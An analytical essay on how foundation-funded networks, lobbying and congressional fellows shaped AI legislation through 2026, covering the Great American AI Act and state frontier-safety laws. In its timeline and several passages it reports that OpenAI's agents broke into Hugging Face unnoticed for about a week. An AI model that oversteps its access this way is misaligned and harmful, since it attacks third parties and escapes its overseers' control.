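Network maps combine grants, jobs and friendships in one picture. They are useful for finding connections to investigate, but a line may stand for a $10 million grant or a conversation at a conference. If each person in a field has 50 professional contacts and none overlap, three steps reach 50 × 50 × 50, or 125,000 people. Contacts overlap heavily in practice, but almost everyone in a field of a few thousand would still be within a few steps of everyone else, so a short chain between two people means very little.

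Totals for a whole network can mislead too. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports, citing the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, that effective altruists spent $5.9 billion over six years to shape the AI debate. That total covers nonprofit grantmaking and left-of-centre political causes as well as lobbying. It is about ten times the $580 million that The Chronicle of Philanthropy attributes to Open Philanthropy for AI safety, and much of the difference probably has nothing to do with AI.

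The same article traces the conservative group Humans First to the Center for AI Safety, whose early money came from Open Philanthropy. Humans First wants the government to approve powerful AI models before release. Amy Kremer, who leads the group, replied that Dustin Moskovitz had not given to the center for several years and that Humans First had separated from the center before she joined. If she is right, these links show where the group came from but not who funds it now. She has an interest in making these claims, but grant records could confirm or refute the one about Moskovitz.

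People who draw such maps also have funders. In 2019 the Energy and Policy Institute published ten case studies of electricity companies that used charitable gifts to influence policy. The institute had received money from charities that support climate action. That funding does not make the case studies wrong, and the same standard should apply to research that Coefficient Giving or Google pays for.

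### From an open letter to FTX in four steps

In autumn 2026 The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, claimed that effective altruists had planned a campaign to slow AI development. Part of its case concerns *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that 1,300 employees of AI companies signed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The newspaper connects one of the letter's organisers to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was once among effective altruism's largest donors.

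| Step | What the newspaper reports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to Guidelight | The nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards gave the letter "organizational support" | Who wrote the letter, and what the support was |
| Guidelight to Page Hedley | Hedley is one of Guidelight's leaders | Whether Hedley worked on the letter |
| Hedley to Longview | Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025 | Whether Longview has ever funded Guidelight |
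| Longview to FTX | Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund | When the money arrived, and what it was for |

If the newspaper's report is accurate, Guidelight's support for the letter is a real link that deserves attention, but the rest of the chain is much weaker. FTX collapsed in November 2022, so the grant must have reached Longview at least a year before Hedley worked there and more than three years before the letter. A bankrupt exchange could not have asked for anything in return. Money could matter here only if Longview or another donor paid Guidelight, and the newspaper reports no such payment.

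Even in a chain without such gaps, influence is less likely to get through with each added step. If each of the four steps independently had a 50% chance of passing influence on, which is a generous assumption, the chance of it passing through all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

The same method would connect The Stanford Review itself to OpenAI through Peter Thiel, who co-founded the newspaper in 1987 and was one of OpenAI's first backers in 2015. It would be unreasonable to conclude from this that OpenAI had ordered the article.

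The investigation is stronger on Encode AI, the other nonprofit behind the letter, which publicly lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among its supporters. That is a direct financial link to donors who want stricter rules. But The Stanford Review also says that Jaan Tallinn founded and leads both organizations, although he was only one of the institute's founders and most of its money came from Vitalik Buterin.

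The newspaper also found signs of planning around Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and warned of disaster on social media. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before his first post. Encode's general counsel was among three people who shared the post within 15 minutes, although Coxon's account had no followers at the time. Someone had clearly arranged the interview in advance, and Encode's lawyer may have known about it, though he could also have read the interview and looked for the account. But planning publicity for a resignation is ordinary and would not show that anyone planned the wider crisis. An email or a draft of the letter from before the break-in would be much better evidence that someone did.

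The published letter cannot have prompted Representative Ted Lieu's bill responding to the break-in, because he introduced the bill on 23 July, five days before the letter appeared. The newspaper notes that Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Lieu's campaign but does not give the amount. Twenty-seven members of Congress later shared Coxon's post, which shows that he had their attention but not that he changed any of their votes.

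### Paying for work that legislators already want to do

Donors may benefit even if they don't change legislators' minds. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a strange use of time if their main aim were persuasion. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists are providing a "legislative subsidy" of labour, research and political intelligence to legislators who share their goals but are short of time.

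The argument starts from legislators' limited time. A legislator who wants to change a law has to draft proposals, find allies and negotiate, which leaves less time for other subjects. Lobbyists specialise, so they can do part of this work more efficiently. Their free help increases what the legislator can get done, so they can have influence without changing what the legislator wants.

The effect of extra staff time depends on how much the office already works on AI. If the office can use the extra hours as it likes and its priorities stay the same, AI would get the same share of them as it gets of current staff time. Given 40 extra hours, an office that spends 30% of its time on AI would put 12 of them into the subject, while one that spends 2% would put in less than one.

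Hall and Deardorff think lobbying usually works more like a matching grant, because the office has to contribute its own time to use the help. If a lobbyist provides a free hour for every hour that staff spend on AI, and staff divide their own time as before, an office that spends 30 hours on AI gains another 30, while one that spends two hours gains two. A lobbyist with limited time should help the more interested office, and should favour committee leaders, who can get more done with the same help.

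Hall and Deardorff wrote about lobbyists, so applying their theory to fellows extends it. A host can assign a fellow any work, which makes a fellow more like the 40 free hours than the matching grant. The Senate Commerce Committee, for instance, had its Horizon fellow work mostly on semiconductors. But an AI specialist is more useful to an office on AI than on farm subsidies, so the extra labour should still go largely into AI.

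The theory predicts that fellows will mostly join offices already interested in their subject, and that those offices will then produce more letters, hearing questions and amendments on that subject. It does not predict that a senator who opposed licensing will come to support it. If many senators changed their positions after taking a fellow, the theory would be missing something important.

Persuasion may matter more in AI policy than Hall and Deardorff's theory suggests. They expect lobbyists to try to change minds when a legislator has weak views, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt. Samuel Hammond heard from congressional staff that some members want only "to do something on AI", which is clearly a weak preference. A lobbyist would seldom spend much time on such an office, because nobody could predict what it would do with the help. A fellow who joined the office for other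 reasons might have considerable influence over what it chose to do.

The theory also explains why host offices' assurances do not settle the dispute over fellows. Hall and Deardorff point out that groups with more money can distort what legislators work on without corrupting anyone. A senator whose work is distorted in this way can still truthfully say that nobody pressured her and that she supported the policy all along.

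### Company donations and comments on regulations

The best evidence that donations affect what nonprofits tell the government comes from federal regulation. Agencies invite comments on proposed rules and explain their final decisions, and researchers can read all of these documents. Bertrand and colleagues collected comments from 2003 to 2016 by 892 large American companies and 11,002 nonprofits that had received money from company foundations. The companies commented on 5,438 rules and the nonprofits on 8,018.

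A company and a nonprofit may comment on the same rules just because they work in the same field, so Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair with itself over time. In the year after a donation, the nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule its donor had commented on. A permanent shared interest would have been there in other years too, so it could not explain the increase.

The nonprofits' comments also became slightly more like their donors' comments. Within the same pair, a recent donation was associated with a rise in similarity of about 0.06 of a standard deviation, though this could plausibly be due to chance. Other comparisons in the paper, which did not follow a single pair over time, gave more certain results of a similar size. Donations made after a comment were not associated with greater similarity, which supports the idea that the money mattered. Bertrand and colleagues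 also found no sign that donors and recipients were using similar words to disagree.

Agencies seemed to pay more attention to a company when one of its recent grantees had commented on the same rule. The agency's explanation was closer to that company's comment than to other companies' comments by 16% of a standard deviation, or about 11% after correcting for each company's usual writing style. Agencies also cited these companies by name 33% more often, but that result comes only from agencies that regularly name commenters. Across all agencies, the estimates were much smaller and some were not statistically significant.

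This is good evidence of a link and of attention, but it does not show that donations changed the rules, because an agency can discuss a company's argument at length and then reject it.

It is also unclear whether a nonprofit changed its opinion to please the donor, or already agreed and used the money to write a comment it could not otherwise afford. Bertrand and colleagues describe an association of children's dentists that called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay before the Coca-Cola Foundation gave it $1 million, and called the evidence "unclear" afterward. The association seems to have changed its position for the money, but a single before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

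Even if the innocent explanation is correct, an agency that does not know about the donation can mistake the company and the nonprofit for independent sources, when the company's money helped the nonprofit express its views. The same problem arises when a foundation funds several like-minded think tanks.

*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3% of large American companies' charitable giving may have political motives. That amount is two and a half times what the companies' political action committees give each year. The estimate concerns hidden motives in company giving, so it cannot simply be applied to Good Ventures, which openly gives money to change policy.

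A researcher could apply the method to AI by collecting think tanks' comments on federal AI rules before and after each grant from a company or foundation. If a donor files no comments, the researcher would need to compare the think tanks' comments with something else, such as the risks and policies the donor names in its grant descriptions.

### What access to a senator is worth

Former congressional staff earn good money as lobbyists, either because they understand legislation or because they know legislators. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues separated the two explanations by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a senator who later left office. These lobbyists lost a powerful contact but kept their knowledge of legislation, so a drop in their income would show that the contact had been worth money.

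Lobbyists' revenue dropped by 24% when a senator they had worked for left office, and three years later it was still about 20% lower. For the median lobbyist, the initial drop was about $182,000 a year in fees from the contracts they worked on, not all of which would have been their own pay. The data cover 1998 to 2008 and include 88 lobbyists whose senator left. Their revenue did not start falling before the senator's departure, which makes it unlikely that they were already in decline.

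The loss was larger when the senator had more power over taxes or spending. It was 36% for lobbyists who had worked for a senator on the Finance Committee and 31% for those who had worked for one on the Appropriations Committee. Lobbyists whose senator sat on neither committee had no significant loss.

Clients therefore pay a high price for access, but Blanes i Vidal and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that clients get better laws in return. A company might pay for a contact who never gets it anything, just as it might pay for advertising that doesn't work. The researchers also think their results fit theories based on connections better than theories based purely on expertise, such as Hall and Deardorff's. The two kinds of theory are easier to reconcile for fellows, who bring expertise and make connections during their placements. A placement organisation could be supplying free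 labour during the fellowship and creating valuable contacts for later, even if it intended only one of these.

### Staff who misread their own voters

Fellows can influence legislators only if staff have some independent effect on what legislators do. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) cites research by Jacob Montgomery and Brendan Nyhan that supports such an effect. Members of Congress who had exchanged senior staff behaved more alike than their other characteristics would predict. This finding comes closest to showing that an adviser can carry a point of view from one office to another, although members may also hire from offices they already resemble in ways that are hard to measure.

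In an August 2016 survey, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked chiefs of staff and legislative directors what their constituents thought about gun control, limits on carbon pollution, repeal of the Affordable Care Act, infrastructure spending and the minimum wage, then compared the answers with opinion polls. The aides misjudged constituents' opinions on all five issues, often thinking constituents were more conservative than they were. Aides who had more contact with businesses and conservative groups made larger mistakes, as did aides whose own opinions differed from their constituents'.

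They also asked aides whether they had ever changed their mind about a bill after a group gave their boss a campaign contribution. Because this question was more sensitive, they used a list experiment to get honest answers. Some respondents see a list of harmless statements, others see the same list with the sensitive one added, and everyone reports only how many are true of them. If the average is 2.00 for the shorter list and 2.45 for the longer one, about 45% of the people who saw the longer list must have counted the sensitive statement.

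The actual estimate was also about 45%, but only 101 people answered the survey, a response rate of 9.6%. If they were split evenly into two groups and their answers typically varied by about one statement, the margin of error would be nearly 40 percentage points either way. Some aides probably do this, but the result gives little idea how many.

For fellows, the finding about aides' own opinions is probably more relevant than the one about contributions. An AI specialist who thinks catastrophe is likely, or one who thinks the fear is absurd, may sincerely overestimate how many voters agree. But the respondents were permanent senior staff, not fellows, and the survey included no questions about AI. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also say they measured how staff see public opinion, not how staff change policy.

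### Why active offices make fellows look effective

No one appears to have published a study that measures what congressional fellows change in the offices that host them. Comparing offices that had a fellow with offices that did not could easily show a large effect where none exists.

In a hypothetical Congress of 100 offices, 30 already work on AI, and 20 of those take a fellow. The other 70 do little on AI, and five of them take a fellow. With or without a fellow, the offices already working on AI introduce an AI bill 60% of the time, and the others do so 10% of the time.

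| Offices | Number | Expected number with an AI bill | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, with a fellow | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Active, without a fellow | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Inactive, with a fellow | 5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Inactive, without a fellow | 65 | 6.5 | 10% |
| All with a fellow | 25 | 12.5 | 50% |
| All without a fellow | 75 | 12.5 | About 17% |

In this hypothetical example, fellows have no effect, but offices with fellows introduce AI bills three times as often as other offices because the offices that took fellows were already more likely to do so. If each fellow instead raised an office's chance of introducing a bill by 10 percentage points, the gap would be 43 points, more than four times the true effect.

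A researcher who knew which offices were active could avoid the mistake by comparing each office only with others of the same kind. In the real Congress, nobody has that information. Past bills and speeches are a reasonable substitute, but they would miss a senator who became interested in AI last month and applied for a fellow for that reason. The senator's next bill would then look like the fellow's work.

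This problem affects favourable claims as much as hostile ones. A critic may count the AI bills from offices with Horizon fellows as evidence of a donor's reach, and a placement organisation may count the same bills as evidence that its programme works. Both assume that the offices would not have produced those bills without the fellows.

### A comparison that could settle the matter

A better study would compare offices that got a fellow with offices that made the same fellow an offer but were turned down. Horizon says most of its fellows receive more than one offer, so such offices should exist. Both groups would have shown the same interest at the same time, so a later difference between them would be much harder to explain by interest alone.

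Fellows might still choose the busier office, which would bring back some of the old problem. Placement organisations could remove it by asking fellows who like two offices equally to let a lottery decide. The political scientist Adam Zelizer has already run field experiments that randomly assigned state legislators to receive a policy briefing. A briefing is a much smaller intervention than a year of full-time help, so the size of its effect would be a poor guide to the effect of a fellow.

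The researchers should choose what to count before the fellows arrive. They could record each office's AI bills, amendments, letters and hearing questions from a year before the fellows' arrival to two years after. People who don't know which offices got a fellow could then judge whether each member's positions had changed. More activity with the same positions would support Hall and Deardorff, while a change in positions would suggest persuasion.

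Researchers should also record which risks each office works on. Suppose offices that won a Horizon fellow moved towards catastrophic risk, while offices that won a TechCongress fellow moved towards privacy. That would be good evidence that the choice of programme affects Congress's agenda, even if both groups introduced the same number of bills. It would not show that a donor had planned the shift, since the fellows' own backgrounds could produce the same pattern.

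The main practical difficulty is that there are few fellows. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share of offices that introduce an AI bill, researchers would need about 90 offices in each group. AAAS's 2025–26 class had six AI fellows in Congress, and eight of TechCongress's January 2025 fellows had AI in their portfolio. At that rate, the two programmes would need more than six years to supply 90 AI fellows, even if every placement had a close runner-up office for comparison. Adding Horizon's fellows would shorten the wait, as would counting letters and hearing questions, which are more frequent than bills. Some losing offices would also find a fellow elsewhere, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

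The study would need help from the placement organisations, which are most likely to know which offices made an offer to a fellow who went elsewhere. These organisations have reasons both to help and to refuse. Finding a large effect would please donors who want Congress to do more about AI, but it would make it harder for Horizon to argue that its fellows merely provide expertise.

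## What the networks sought and what became law

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2026. It had not created the licensing system that several researchers funded by Open Philanthropy recommended in 2023, or enacted the federal ban on state AI rules that technology companies wanted. Groups worried about catastrophic risk did better in the states, three of which have passed safety laws for developers of the most advanced models.

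| Proposal | Main supporters | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal licences for developers of advanced AI | Researchers at RAND and CNAS; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Senators Blumenthal and Hawley | Never passed |
| Reports to the federal government on training and safety tests | The Biden White House, with RAND's help | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Published safety plans and incident reports | AI safety groups; Anthropic, in California | Law in three states; pending in a House bill |
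| Pre-emption of state AI rules | Technology trade associations; the Trump White House | The Senate rejected it in 2025; a narrower version is pending in the House |
| Tighter limits on chip sales to China | Analysts at think tanks that Good Ventures funds; Anthropic | Trump loosened the limits in December 2025; Congress is negotiating new ones |

### What came of the 2023 proposals

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine AI Insight Forums in the autumn of 2023. In May 2024 he and his three main allies on AI, all of whom had hosted Horizon fellows, published a policy roadmap. They asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence, but they left most decisions about regulation to committees and did not propose a licensing law.

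Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley came closer, but their September 2023 licensing framework never became law. Their September 2025 bill for a mandatory testing programme at the Department of Energy has not become law either.

Outside groups can influence an executive order much faster than a statute because an order needs no vote in Congress, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly. Trump revoked the October 2023 executive order, to which RAND contributed, on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was issued.

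Chip exports followed a similar course. The Biden administration restricted sales to China, but in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. In November a scandal over Nvidia's leadership and one of its large customers led members of both parties to seek tighter limits in the annual defence bill, and they already had several export bills to draw on. Analysts and fellows may have helped make those bills possible, but the scandal explains much better why Congress took them up that month.

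### The fight over state laws

By 2025 the technology industry's main request was pre-emption. Shaw reported that the Information Technology Industry Council and its members lobbied for a federal framework that would override state rules, limit developers' liability and keep safety standards voluntary. Another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimated, using its own assumptions, that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

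In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. AI safety groups had opposed the moratorium, but so had child-safety campaigners and state officials from both parties, so the safety groups can claim little credit for such a lopsided vote. The vote also shows how little the industry could achieve with its much larger lobbying budget once the issue became public and unpopular.

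Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

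White House pressure could still work on a single state legislature. In February 2026 the White House told a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans, and the bill died in the state Senate. The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to reintroduce the bill.

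Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 but signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. New York and Illinois also passed safety laws for frontier models (the most advanced ones). WXXI News reported that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. They wanted comments on it before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

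The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The obligations of a company that trains one would depend on the combined revenue of the company and its affiliates in the previous year.

| Revenue | Main duties |
|---|---|
| $50 million or less | None of those below |
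| More than $50 million | Publish a report on each new frontier model; tell the government about a critical safety incident within 15 days |
| More than $500 million | The same, plus publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and hire a licensed outside auditor |

A critical safety incident could be a theft of the model, a failure of its safeguards or a loss of control over it. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The maximum penalty for most violations would be $1 million a day. Because the duties in the table depend on a developer's revenue, a new company with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could train a frontier model without taking on any of them.

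Obernolte and Trahan define "catastrophic risk" to include harms far smaller than extinction. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

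Auditors would judge whether a company had reduced this risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. If a model with $1 billion in expected benefits had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be $100 million and the model would pass. An auditor who put the chance at 1 in 100 would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and fail the same model. Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary at least that much, so the result could depend heavily on who did the audit.

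The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, would license the auditors. Obernolte and Trahan would authorise $100 million a year for the centre through 2029. The companies would hire their own auditors and presumably pay them, as they do for financial audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no power for the auditors or the centre to stop a release, although federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to order compliance. The public could not use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the audit reports, and almost nobody could sue an auditor who missed a danger.

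One short section near the end covers outside-funded fellows. Before a fellow worked on AI for a federal agency under the act, the fellow and the agency's head would have to certify that the fellow would not perform an "inherently governmental function". Each agency's inspector general would report every year on who paid each fellow and what the fellow did. These reports would fill much of the gap left by the 1970 personnel law, under which agencies keep the agreements in their own files. But they would go to the White House budget office and congressional committees, not automatically to the public, and the section does not cover fellows in Congress.

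The most disputed part of the draft was a three-year pre-emption of state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on marking AI-generated content.

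As the word "federalize" suggests, the draft's main ideas probably came from California's SB 53. Both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a $500 million revenue line, harm thresholds of 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion in damage, and deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours. Encode AI, which lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among its supporters, was an official sponsor of SB 53. This is the clearest path from donors worried about catastrophic risk to the text of a federal proposal, and it ran through state legislation rather than a congressional fellowship. The donors cannot take all the credit, because Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, and a panel of academics appointed by Newsom recommended much of its approach.

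Safety groups nevertheless opposed the draft because of pre-emption. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to loss of control but thought it overrode more protection than it provided. The Information Technology Industry Council welcomed the draft, but others in industry opposed it. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee.

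### A smaller bill, and a rewrite

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill based on the draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It keeps the draft's risk plans, audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its pre-emption is narrower than the draft's. States could not add new obligations for developers on those three subjects, but could still protect minors and regulate companies that use AI.

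On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor" pre-emption, under which the federal rules would be a minimum and more protective state laws would stay in force. She also wants companies to disclose any use of AI to build new AI models with little human involvement, and auditors to examine it. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She has not released the full text.

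### Did catastrophic risk displace present harms?

The Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji worried in 2023 that talk of extinction would steer Congress away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, she called the funded network's focus "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown professor, doubted that anyone had shown how likely the feared catastrophes were. He also thought legislators would deal with AI only once, so whoever set the agenda would crowd out everyone else. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can and should discuss both kinds of risk.

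Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of the displacement charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

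This is good evidence that the public can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about Congress, because a survey participant can easily worry about two things, but a committee that holds a hearing on loss of control has one fewer day for a hearing on biased lending software. Venkatasubramanian's argument was about legislators' time, which Hoes and Gilardi did not measure.

The laws passed so far give the charge little support. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 131 AI laws enacted by states in 2025, and Shaw lists discrimination, privacy, deepfakes and automated hiring among that year's subjects. Trahan's office named frontier safety laws in three states. Even if all three had passed in 2025, they would be about 2% of the total.

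Congress has also acted more readily on present harms. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including those made with AI, without the consent of the people shown. On 16 September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill meant to make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, but the Senate then blocked it (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). The House has never held a comparable vote on catastrophic risk. At the start of December, eight of the ten newest entries in Hendrix and Jackson's tracker of promised technology investigations concerned Nvidia, one concerned government surveillance and one Google's dealings with schools.

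The critics have a stronger case with the Great American AI Act. The bill does address present concerns, since 21 of its 45 sections after the title deal with education and jobs. But most of those 21 would create studies, surveys, grants or prizes, while the rules on catastrophic risk carry fines of up to $1 million a day. No section is mainly about bias, copyright or privacy. On misinformation, the bill would do little more than provide for research into detecting AI-generated content and set a penalty for impersonating federal officials.

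Pre-emption would also have removed California's law on training-data summaries, one of the few existing laws that address Raji's concerns. Writers and artists can use the summaries to look for signs that a developer used their work. The draft would have exchanged those summaries for federal rules on catastrophe. The industry asked for pre-emption, while the safety groups opposed this exchange. If present harms lost out here, it was mainly because the industry wanted fewer state rules, not because of excessive worry about extinction.

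Colorado also fits this explanation. Its 2024 AI Act was among the most ambitious state laws against discrimination by automated systems. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements. Attention to catastrophic risk played no obvious part in the change.

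### Would licensing protect the leading companies?

Raji thought licensing would entrench the few companies that could cope with it. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that it would burden those companies most and spare smaller ones because they build less dangerous systems. Venkatasubramanian disagreed with Levine because he thought any limit on who could work on risky AI would give today's leading companies a head start. He saw "an agenda to control the development of large language models".

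Both sides could be right. Suppose a licence costs $10 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork, and companies with revenue of $500 million or less do not need one.

| Annual revenue | Cost of the licence | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | None | 0% |
| $600 million | $10 million | 1.7% |
| $20 billion | $10 million | 0.05% |

The smallest company gains an advantage over the others, as Levine said. But the middle company, which is the most likely to become a serious competitor, pays over 30 times the share of its revenue that the largest pays. Licensing also lets officials refuse an applicant, which could harm it far more than the fee would, especially if the officials rely on the leading companies for technical advice. Levine did not address this risk in his reply.

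Companies were divided over licensing, which one would not expect if it clearly served them. Altman urged it in 2023, while Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed it. By 2026 the large companies' trade associations were lobbying for voluntary standards, OpenAI's president was funding a super PAC that favours light regulation, and Anthropic was funding a group on the other side. It was reasonable at the time to suspect Altman of self-interest, particularly since OpenAI had privately asked European officials for lighter rules. But later events do not support the charge that the industry as a whole wanted licensing for its own benefit.

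The industry now makes a version of Raji's argument. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at a December event that inconsistent state rules fall hardest on small businesses. He is right that fixed costs hurt small companies more, but his association represents large ones. A revenue threshold like California's would protect small developers without taking away the states' powers.

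*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts to examine the wider risk of regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that put too much weight on some goals. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy and ten mentioned influence over academics. The study records what a small group believed before the largest fights over pre-emption, and does not measure how often capture happened. Their fear of weak or absent rules has held up better than the 2023 fear that companies would use strict licensing to shut out rivals.

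The Great American AI Act would not have required developers to get licences. Regulatory capture could instead come through the Act's auditors, whose income would depend on the companies they inspect. The centre could revoke an auditor's licence for a serious failure of independence, but only if it detected the failure.

### Why Congress turned to AI safety in 2026

Several things happened close together in 2026 that could explain why Congress became more interested in AI safety. Their order rules out some explanations.

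| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic alerts the Trump administration to Mythos, a model it considers too dangerous to release publicly |
| 4 June | Obernolte and Trahan release the Great American AI Act |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' part in the attack |
| 23 July | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and Ted Lieu's bill |
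| 28 July | 1,300 AI company employees sign an open letter |
| 15 September | Ten House members ask their leaders to act on AI |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers |
| 19 November | Trahan publishes her rewrite |

Obernolte and Trahan published the main ideas in the FRONTIER Act five weeks before the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot explain those ideas. Mythos might have added urgency. On the day the draft came out, Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, called Mythos essential to understanding the need for legislation (Steidler (2026), in *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*). But Mythos also came too late to be the origin, because the sponsors built on an earlier House task force and on state laws from 2025.

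The breach could still have affected when the FRONTIER Act was introduced. Two days is too little time to write such a bill, but enough to decide to introduce it. The breach's effect was much clearer by September, when the ten House members cited incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as "warning shots" and complained that OpenAI had not known for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026).

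At least four of the ten, including Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu, had put forward AI bills or drafts before the letter. So the incidents seem to have made members who were already convinced more insistent, and there is less evidence that they changed sceptics' minds. House leaders did not take up a safety bill. The Speaker cancelled the next day's votes, and the House left for its election recess a day early.

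The employees' open letter came too late to prompt either July bill. It may have added to the pressure in September, and the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon probably did. But members of Congress could point to an actual break-in, so they had less need for warnings.

Election spending does not explain the overall turn well, because by June the main super PAC for lighter rules had outspent the groups allied with Public First. Spending on the safety side may have reassured members who feared attack ads, but testing that would require comparing races with and without that spending.

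Public opinion probably mattered more. In an NBC exit poll, over half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined the two subjects, so some of those voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills. Members who want to please them could vote for audits of frontier models, cheaper power or both.

The foundation-funded networks had worked fairly steadily for years before 2026, so their work doesn't explain the sudden change well. It better explains why legislators had definitions, thresholds and audit plans ready when they wanted them. Without the networks, Congress might have responded to the same break-in with a cybersecurity bill, or it might have borrowed California's law anyway, although that law also had a sponsor whose donors worry about catastrophe.

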